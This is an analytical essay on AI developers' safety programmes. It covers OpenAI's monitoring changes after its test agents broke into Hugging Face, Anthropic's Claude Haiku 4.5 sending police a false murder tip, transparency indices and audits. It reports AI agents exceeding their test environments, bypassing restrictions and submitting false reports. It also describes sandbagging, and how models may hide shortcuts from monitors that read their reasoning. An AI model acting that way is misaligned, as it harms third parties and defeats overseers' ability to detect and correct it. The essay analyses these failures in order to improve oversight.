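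OpenAI already had an incident plan that listed employee reports as a way to detect problems. Part of the difficulty was that the agents' behaviour wasn't clearly a safety or a security problem, and OpenAI keeps separate plans for the two. A security engineer repairing a broken service could easily treat the behaviour as an ordinary technical fault.

The design of the test made the problem worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Routine quality control to check for impossible tasks might have removed much of the agents' reason to look for help elsewhere.

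Not For Private Gain argues that the published details strongly suggest the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. The May and June warnings support this, though stopping the test in June might not have been enough, because a pause helps only if someone uses it to find out what the warning means. When OpenAI interrupted its tests after the July outage, agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart.

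OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion in great detail but doesn't explain why on-call staff let the test continue or who approved the restart in July. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour independently, but in August OpenAI was still reviewing its own handling of the warnings.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning.

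OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

On 19 July, by comparison, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. During that time, the agents got further into OpenAI's own systems.

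The second target may be the most important change because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did in June. Under the new rule, the people who traced the June alert to real activity could hardly have called it false, but they might still have let the test run if the system had given the alert a lower priority.

Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. If the monitored work took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add about 5% to the total, so The Next Web overstated it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". Even 5% would be a large expense, and it would be tempting to cut after a year with few incidents.

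Software now monitors for problems, does the first sorting of alerts and pages staff. People decide whether an alert is real, whether to pause the work, whom to tell and when to restart. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who makes these decisions and building tools that would automatically stop an evaluation if nobody answers a page. Eventually it wants software to shut down the most serious cases without waiting for a person.

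Automatic shutdown makes sense for agents that can do a lot of damage in half an hour, but restarting them requires a person to understand what went wrong and answer for the decision to continue.

False alarms could weaken the new system. Suppose OpenAI monitors a million agent runs a day and wrongly pages staff about one in 100,000. Staff would get ten false pages a day and spend five hours investigating them if each took the full 30 minutes. After dismissing 300 false alarms in a month, they may well be too quick to dismiss a real one. OpenAI hasn't published its actual false-alarm rate.

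The new system also depends partly on models writing down what they are doing, and a mistake in training could undermine this.

If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model might stop taking such shortcuts, or it might keep taking them without mentioning them.

A monitor that reads only the reasoning couldn't detect the difference. OpenAI's detectors and its checks on models' actions offer some protection against this because neither relies entirely on what the model writes.

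### Anthropic's false police tip

In August, Anthropic built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts by models to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also ran automated monitors over records of its recent tests of unreleased models. It found faulty set-ups that models had exploited, but none that had led to a compromise of systems outside the test environment.

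Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company disclosed the incident on 9 October.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the model's false homicide tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also noted.

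The August measures were poorly suited to catching this. Claude was allowed to use the internet, so there was no escape to detect. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so a search of tests on unreleased models would have missed it. OpenAI's new monitoring rule has a similar gap because it covers only models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a much weaker model can still waste detectives' time.

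Anthropic's October disclosure also described models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting round restrictions on paid data. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This rule is blunt but sensible, given how long the company took to notice the behaviour.

### What the disclosures show

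These disclosures can be read as evidence that the programmes work. OpenAI published its staff's mistaken advice, and Anthropic disclosed a false tip that the police system had already marked as spam. A company with no monitoring would have had less to disclose, so judging companies by the number of incidents they publish would penalise the most open ones.

This reading fits the false tip better than the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to the police. OpenAI then moved quickly and by 23 July had reported shutting down all work using the family of models responsible. This is evidence of good containment, which is only one part of incident response.

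The other reading is that developers introduce controls after the capabilities those controls are meant to limit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this reading. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, so it could probably have extended the same methods to its hacking tests before July. Anthropic likewise restricted its models' internet access after they had misused it.

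The second reading explains the summer's incidents better, although the disclosures should make repeats less likely. The next incident will be a fairer test of the new controls. After the first warning that staff noticed, OpenAI took about eight weeks to work out what its agents had done, and the police put Anthropic's delay at two months. If the new monitoring works as OpenAI describes, the company should need only hours next time.

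## What outside scores, audits and surveys say about maturity

In February 2026 Google wrote that its approach to responsible AI had "continued to mature" and was "now fully embedded" in its product development and research. A fully embedded process should reach every model and product. Google describes its reviews, tests and filters but doesn't say what share of launches went through each of them, so nobody outside the company can check whether the process is fully embedded.

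### Google's "mature" rating

A year earlier, Google had reported that a third-party evaluation against the NIST framework and ISO 42001 rated Google Cloud AI "mature", a result that sounds more independent.

The third party was Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm that Google had invited. Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* that in late 2023 the firm looked at only one product, Vertex AI, the platform on which Google's cloud customers build their own AI systems. Coalfire broke NIST's four functions into 72 assessment objectives. For ISO 42001, it interviewed staff, as in a rehearsal for a certification audit.

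Two Google executives, Manfra and Godfrey, use the word "mature" in the headline of *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, their companion post to Coalfire's article. They also quote a Coalfire assessor, who says Google's AI principles "provide a mature foundation for AI development". He says the principles date back more than a decade, although Google adopted them in 2018. Coalfire's article itself never calls Google "mature", gives no score and lists no gaps.

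Coalfire may have given Google a formal rating in private, but the only public evidence is praise for Google's principles that accompanied a review of one cloud platform almost three years ago. That evidence contains no information about how Google DeepMind decides whether to release a Gemini model. Coalfire also sells AI advisory services, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with large clients.

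The ISO 42001 certification Google later obtained for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace is better evidence, because a certifier has to audit a company against a published standard. But the standard covers how a company manages its AI work, so a company can meet it and still release a harmful model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academic researchers, most of them at Stanford, have scored AI developers' openness since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), graded 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. One indicator covers whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another covers whether outsiders could reproduce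 its risk tests.

Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six companies from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
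| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Microsoft | Not scored | 62 | Declined to take part |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The large fall in the average since 2024 is hard to interpret because both the test and the mix of companies changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) acknowledges the new criteria, but its title is stronger than the averages justify.

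Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. Companies also became less willing to cooperate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

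Microsoft was one of the companies that declined, though it had taken part in 2024 with Phi-2, a small model. Wan and colleagues list some of the companies' reasons without saying who gave which. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third that it was too busy. The researchers scored six companies that hadn't submitted reports, but not Microsoft, so the index has no current score for the company that describes its release reviews most fully.

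A total score also hides large differences between topics. The table shows the share of indicators each company satisfied in five areas.

| Area | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where training data came from | 25% | 33% | 8% | 33% |
| Risks and risk testing | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 43% | 71% | 29% |
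| Rules for users and their enforcement | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

OpenAI scored lower than Google overall but disclosed much more about risks and safeguards. It lost most of its points on data and computing, where it satisfied at most 3 of 34 indicators. An author worried about copyright and a regulator worried about cyberattacks could reasonably rank the two companies in opposite orders.

Only three of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test result comes from memorised answers.

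Scores depend partly on how much effort a company puts into the process. The average rose by almost 10 points between the first and final scoring, mostly because companies clarified or updated their disclosures. A 6-point gap, such as the one between Google and OpenAI, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI looks firmer, because Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, even though it wrote no report of its own.

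### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses whether companies' practices are good enough, which is harder than checking whether companies publish them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
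| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall, July 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Overall, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. Microsoft is missing from this index too, because it wasn't among the nine companies the Institute assessed.

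The grades have changed little in half a year. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few rose above a C in the previous edition either. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may mean almost nothing, since its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Institute had also added indicators on major safety incidents and military use.

These grades are expert opinions, and outsiders can't see much of how the experts reached them. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all seven reviewers agreed or that their grades ranged from A to F.

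Two of the ten indicators in the information-sharing grade also reward agreement with the Institute. A company gets credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing an Institute-organised statement from October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A company could run excellent release reviews and still have honest reasons not to sign. These two indicators should affect only the information-sharing grade.

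The written recommendations are more useful than the grades. In early July, only days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Institute published a recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". Using mostly public evidence, the Institute identified internal models as a weak spot, though it didn't quite predict the break-in, which happened during a test rather than through wide use inside the company.

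The Institute also wanted OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of executives.

### What published evidence leaves out

The Institute bases its grades largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The survey added some private detail, but only five of the nine companies completed it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the five.

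Scores based on published material can understate or overstate what a company actually does. A company that tests every health feature with clinicians but never writes about it would score lower than one that publishes a good clinician-testing policy that its busiest teams ignore.

IBM, which scored 95 points, disclosed that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build and gave outsiders enough detail to replicate the model's training data. This shows that a developer can be very open if it wants to be, but not how IBM would handle a model that can break into well-protected computers, since IBM hasn't had to handle one.

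When the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index came out, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the *Guardian* that the company's safety work extended well beyond what the index had captured. That is surely true, since every large developer does safety work it doesn't publish. But outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished work is good, so they have no reason to raise Google's grade.

Companies also give reasons for withholding information on particular topics. Google told Wan and colleagues that describing its training data could help people poison it, and that precise figures for computing power could expose trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic gave a standard answer for 27 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Google's reasons are fairly convincing for the exact design of a model, but much less so for the results of risk tests, which a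 company can summarise without revealing how to build anything. Both companies described their measures against model theft, where one might expect the most caution.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure. This may leave less information for people compiling public indexes, even if regulators learn more.

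Rankings also depend on the subject. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on how they disclose changes to a model after release. OpenAI came first with 62% of the available points, Meta came last with about 22%, and the average was 44%. But OpenAI trails both Google and Anthropic on general transparency. Meta ranks below all three here and on both indexes, so the finding that it discloses less than its main rivals looks well supported. The order of the other three is much less certain.

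### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Outsiders can test disclosure promises more easily than claims of maturity, because they can see when a document appears. In February 2025 Google said it regularly published model cards and technical reports, including cards for its most capable models. At the 2024 Seoul summit, it had also promised greater public transparency about its safety work.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It labelled the model "experimental", but within days anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google published a short model card on 16 April and added more detail later.

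Google said that an experimental release is part of testing and that it publishes full documentation when a model becomes generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that stage in June, so the model card was early by Google's own rule. But in August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Stanford HAI also describes the release of the model card and technical report as "significantly delayed".

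The critics have the better argument. A model poses the same risks to a free user whatever its label, and people most need to know the limits of an early version. This model also reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google had a written disclosure practice but could decide when it applied by choosing a label, and the missing card didn't delay the launch.

A late model card doesn't prove that the tests were late, and Google seems to have learned from the delay. When it launched Gemini 3 later that year, it published a report on how it had tested the model for severe risks and why it considered the model safe to deploy.

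### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator with access to a company's internal data can check things that no index can. METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, published a study based on such access in November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR assessed whether Anthropic's AI was speeding up the development of more AI, which matters for safety because a faster pace leaves less time to test each model and build safeguards for the next one.

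METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

The disagreement concerned the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

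Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the AI Safety Index and scores higher for transparency than Google, OpenAI and Meta. Yet one of its risk reports was too reassuring about a subject given special attention in its safety policy, and it took an outsider with access to internal data to show this. Anthropic would probably have earned credit in an index for publishing the report.

Outsiders have little means of checking METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers. This is a plausible safety concern, since evidence of how AI speeds up research might show rivals how to do the same, but a company would also want to withhold such evidence for purely commercial reasons.

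Even so, an independent judgement based on secret evidence is much better than the company's own judgement based on the same evidence. The main weakness of the arrangement is that it required Anthropic's consent, and a developer with something worse to hide could refuse. METR also answered only one question about one company in one month.

### The White House Accord's auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Microsoft. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

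These dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

Promising a safety team changes little at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which already employ safety staff, unless the standards also define how independent those staff must be. The auditors could change more, but companies must choose them a month before the standards are due. Companies will therefore agree on the scope of the audits before anyone knows what the audits have to cover.

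Auditors usually distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. They can check in a few weeks whether the design would work if people followed it. Checking its operation means examining records over a period, often six months or more, so an auditor who starts in January 2027 can't report much about operation before the summer.

Audits would be most valuable for checking how programmes operate. At OpenAI, an auditor could check every serious alert from a six-month period to see whether staff followed the 30-minute rule for pausing tests. An auditor could also count how many launches reviewers delayed or refused.

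Sampling limits what such checks can prove. Suppose a company launches 2,500 products in a year, and an auditor picks 60 at random and finds that all of them went through review. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% skipped review, but that means up to roughly 120 launches could have skipped it. The sample also can't include AI products that nobody recorded as AI.

Audits would miss some failures. A check that staff followed approved rules would not have caught the problem with Meta's chatbot guidelines, because the rules themselves were bad. An auditor also cannot certify that OpenAI's safeguards reduce a risk enough while its framework sets no limit on the risk that may remain. The January standards could help if they set specific requirements, such as a maximum delay for reviewing alerts. If they only require companies to have a process, most of the six could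 probably pass immediately.

Another concern is that a company paying its own auditor can replace one that causes trouble. Financial auditing has the same problem, but the law requires those audits, regulators inspect the auditors, and investors can sue over false accounts. If the AI auditors have no such backing, publishing the audits would be the best substitute, but the reported terms don't mention publication.

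### Surveys of company maturity

Surveys cover far more companies than any index or audit, but in much less depth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that more organisations are adopting responsible-AI policies, but that progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

Four surveys are meant to measure maturity or something close to it. Reuel and colleagues, whose five-stage scale appeared at the start, ran one with researchers from the consultancy Accenture. Two other consultancies, McKinsey and BCG, each ran another. The Thomson Reuters Foundation works with UNESCO to run the fourth, the AI Company Data Initiative, which collects information on companies' AI practices.

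| Survey | Sample | Method | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,000 companies in 20 industries and 19 regions | Executives say which measures are in place, and researchers calculate the stage | No company reached the top stage for both plans and practice |
| McKinsey, 2026 | About 500 organisations | Respondents rate their own practices on a four-level scale | Average of 2.3 out of 4, up from 2.0 a year earlier |
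| AI Company Data Initiative | 2,972 companies | Mostly companies' public documents | More companies disclose an AI strategy than the safeguards behind it |
| BCG, 2021 | More than 1,000 large organisations | Executives rate their progress, and BCG compares this with the practices they report | 55% overrated themselves |

The increase in McKinsey's maturity score from 2.0 to 2.3 is probably too large to be random variation in samples of this size, but it could reflect a change in who answered. Managers may also rate the same practices higher after a year of presentations on AI governance because they have learned what a good answer looks like.

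The BCG result is the most useful for judging claims such as Google's, because it compares what executives believed with what they said their companies did. BCG put 21% of organisations in its top stage, "leading", and 14% in its lowest, "lagging". The 55% may be an underestimate, because BCG relied on the practices executives reported, which they could also exaggerate. But the survey is more than five years old and predates ChatGPT, and many executives in 2021 were rating programmes that hardly existed yet.

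McKinsey, BCG and Accenture all sell advice on responsible AI, so they benefit from finding that most companies are making progress but have a long way to go. That finding flatters their existing clients and can also worry companies that might hire them. It may still be right, but stronger evidence would come from researchers who publish their full questionnaire and check some of the answers against documents.

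### What the surveys imply for large developers

Most companies in these surveys use AI that somebody else built, so their averages can't be applied directly to Microsoft, Google or OpenAI. A retailer that scores 2 out of 4 may have bought a customer-service chatbot and never written a policy for it. Large developers have central reviewers, full-time red teams and written standards, and would probably score well above average on these scales.

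Large developers' higher scores don't mean that their programmes are adequate, because these companies need to do much more. A few careful checks may be enough for a retailer's chatbot, but OpenAI has to contain models that can find unknown flaws in other companies' software. It failed to do so in July, even though most of the surveyed companies couldn't match its safety programme.

The finding about overconfidence probably applies to large developers better than the averages do. Their executives have the same reasons as other executives to think well of their own programmes, and more at stake in public. The METR review is a direct example, since Anthropic's staff had the data and still published an estimate that was too low. One example doesn't show how common overconfidence is, and nobody has compared the claims and practices of all the large developers.

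A proper comparison would need only about half a dozen companies, the same questions for each, and an outsider to check the answers against internal records. The Accord's auditors could do most of this if the companies let them publish the results.

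## Why the programmes remain immature

Large developers have money, skilled staff and detailed written rules, so inexperience alone can't explain why their programmes still fail in fairly ordinary ways. The most common explanation is that the companies are in a hurry.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

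There were also complaints about which models OpenAI tested. The company had committed to misuse tests in which experts fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow subject) to see how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, for example. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, then a recent model, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI also ran some tests on unfinished versions of models, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

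OpenAI replied that those versions were nearly identical to the ones it released and that automated tests had saved time. It said the industry had no agreed method for fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said OpenAI had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to the *Financial Times* text reposted by Goldbach (2025). Days later, OpenAI added in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up.

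Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the decline. Software can run thousands of test questions on a model overnight, and a modest update needs less testing than a completely new model. But automation doesn't resolve the complaint about fine-tuning, which takes experts, special data and computing power. A short schedule also leaves little time to investigate surprises. A tester who notices something odd three days before launch has to persuade someone to delay it on weak evidence.

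OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, and Sam Altman said it was "a good time" to do so, as The Next Web reported. The slowdown followed the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might be dangerous, so it mainly shows that OpenAI can resist release pressure in an emergency.

Release pressure is also a weak explanation for the break-in itself, which happened during an internal test rather than in the rush before a launch. Nor does it explain why several departments at Meta approved bad rules for its chatbots.

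### When rivals are less careful

Company frameworks show the effect of competition more directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which are the sources for the table, all take account of what rivals do.

| Company | What it allows | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
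| Google | If similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | This is one consideration among several, and the passage doesn't require an announcement |
| Anthropic | Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | It promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures that it can't yet match |

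OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism, as Fortune reported, but its conditions are the strictest of the three. A less noticeable passage may matter more, because it has the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' safeguards, when deciding whether any model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that. A careless competitor could therefore make an ordinary OpenAI release look safer by comparison, even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

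Anthropic's promises don't cover the most likely case, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances but doesn't commit to doing so. The promises apply only to models that reach its threshold for automating research. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, so the gap already matters.

The companies defend these provisions as a response to a collective-action problem, and Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. One of its executives told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly argued that security is worth much less to society if only one developer provides it.

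This is a reasonable argument against promising an unconditional pause, but a less convincing one for weaker safeguards. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, all poorly protected. Each can truthfully say that strengthening its own model would barely reduce the danger, because criminals would use the other two. All three could greatly reduce it by acting together. If OpenAI kept its promise to stay ahead of the careless rival, it would avoid becoming the worst of the three, but it could still end up only slightly better than that rival.

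OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under its clause, and Anthropic says the situation it fears hasn't yet arisen. The clauses are therefore better evidence that competitive pressure exists than that it has already caused harm. In October 2026, OpenAI asked for government interventions "that shift incentives" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

### Staff who have to persuade

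Another explanation is how companies organise and reward the work. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations about current practice, the changes they expected and the arrangements they would like. Most of the work was reactive, and companies often acted only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. It was frequently unclear who was responsible, and employee performance measures captured little of the work's value.

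For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on bringing ethics into product development. They identified three obstacles: companies organised work around product launches, they rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff depended on. Raising a problem could be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

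Ali and colleagues call responsible-AI workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support for their work, much as a founder has to win over investors. This is hard in the case of the blood-test reader, where a specialist wants three more weeks to test the product in Spanish but the product manager's bonus depends on launching this quarter. The manager can quantify the cost of the delay, while the specialist can only point to errors that may never happen. If the tests do prevent errors, she will have no visible harm to cite as evidence that they were needed. She has no authority to insist on the tests, so she depends on the manager's goodwill, which she will need again for the next product.

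These interviews explain the gap between written policy and practice better than release pressure does, but they have clear limits. People with frustrating jobs may be more willing to talk to researchers, and anonymity makes it impossible to rank the companies. Most importantly, the 2021 study predates ChatGPT, and large developers have since given more power to central reviewers.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners about what had led companies to give responsible AI more priority and found no method that worked reliably. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 computing researchers in industry, then worked with them to design a form for assessing the social effects of their research. The need for such a form suggests that some employees lack practical tools as well as authority.

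A 2025 survey of 1,221 people by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* fits the older findings. About 70% said responsible AI was a strategic priority or a regular topic for senior leaders, but only 30% of companies were investing in deeper technical work before spreading it widely. Senior leaders can discuss responsible AI regularly without giving the staff who work on it any power over a launch. Most of the companies surveyed weren't large developers, however.

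The safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 say its rules for working with outside evaluators were unclear. If they are right, even specialists at a leading developer can hold insecure positions.

### Rules that go out of date

AI developers also write rules for a product that keeps changing. They wrote many early rules on the assumption that a company would test one model, decide whether it was safe and release it. An agent can use tools, work for hours and cooperate with copies of itself, so its risks also depend on its permissions and surroundings. Microsoft had to rebuild its Standard partly for this reason.

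OpenAI's framework shows how badly a company can misjudge when a risk will arrive. The 2023 version tracked "model autonomy" as one of its main risks. In 2025 OpenAI split this category. It kept tracking AI self-improvement but moved "long-range autonomy" to a list of subjects for further research because its account of how the harm would happen wasn't mature enough. OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents did something very similar against Hugging Face.

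After the change, OpenAI still required a report on safeguards against a model acting on its own if that model was highly capable in a tracked area such as cybersecurity. But long-range autonomy had no threshold of its own, and OpenAI put off deciding what safeguards it should trigger.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It changed its test for automated AI research in both April and July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

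Part of that test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold improvement. At double speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, making an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold wouldn't count as crossed if progress stayed steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

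Google added a tier to its framework in April 2026 for significant risks below its critical levels. One of the new levels covers stealth and situational awareness, including a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it.

The companies themselves are driving the technology's rapid change, and they could wait to release a new kind of agent until they had rules for it. Some failures also involved old problems. OpenAI could have investigated an alert properly without a new theory of agents, and companies knew long before chatbots that children would use their products.

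### Risks that are hard to measure

Even a company with time and willing staff can't measure some risks reliably. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Weak attack statistics and unreliable AI graders are part of the same problem.

Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to address the uncertainty by calling for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would still be well short of a dangerous capability when testers examined it. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed figure because researchers couldn't say with confidence how large the buffer should be. An unjustified figure may give false comfort, but outsiders can at least check whether the company kept to it.

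Measurement is even harder when models deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by using better methods to draw out the model's abilities, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on those abilities. The second option makes sense, but someone still has to choose the limit without knowing what the model can actually do.

No company can offer convincing proof that its most advanced models are under control, because measurement is poor. But that doesn't explain why companies don't publish how many launches their reviewers delayed, since counting those delays requires no new science.

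### Laws with uncertain dates

Companies also complain that the law keeps changing. The EU's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date would move from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. A company setting its budget that winter had to plan for two possible start dates more than a year apart.

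In the US, the conflict is mostly between state and federal governments. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's remained in force. Colorado had already postponed its own AI law from February to June 2026.

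This uncertainty gives companies a real reason to delay expensive compliance systems that they might have to rebuild, but it does little to excuse weak safety practices. Ignoring a warning about an agent would have been unwise under any plausible EU timetable, and a list of everything a company has launched would be useful under almost any law.

### How supervision worked in banks

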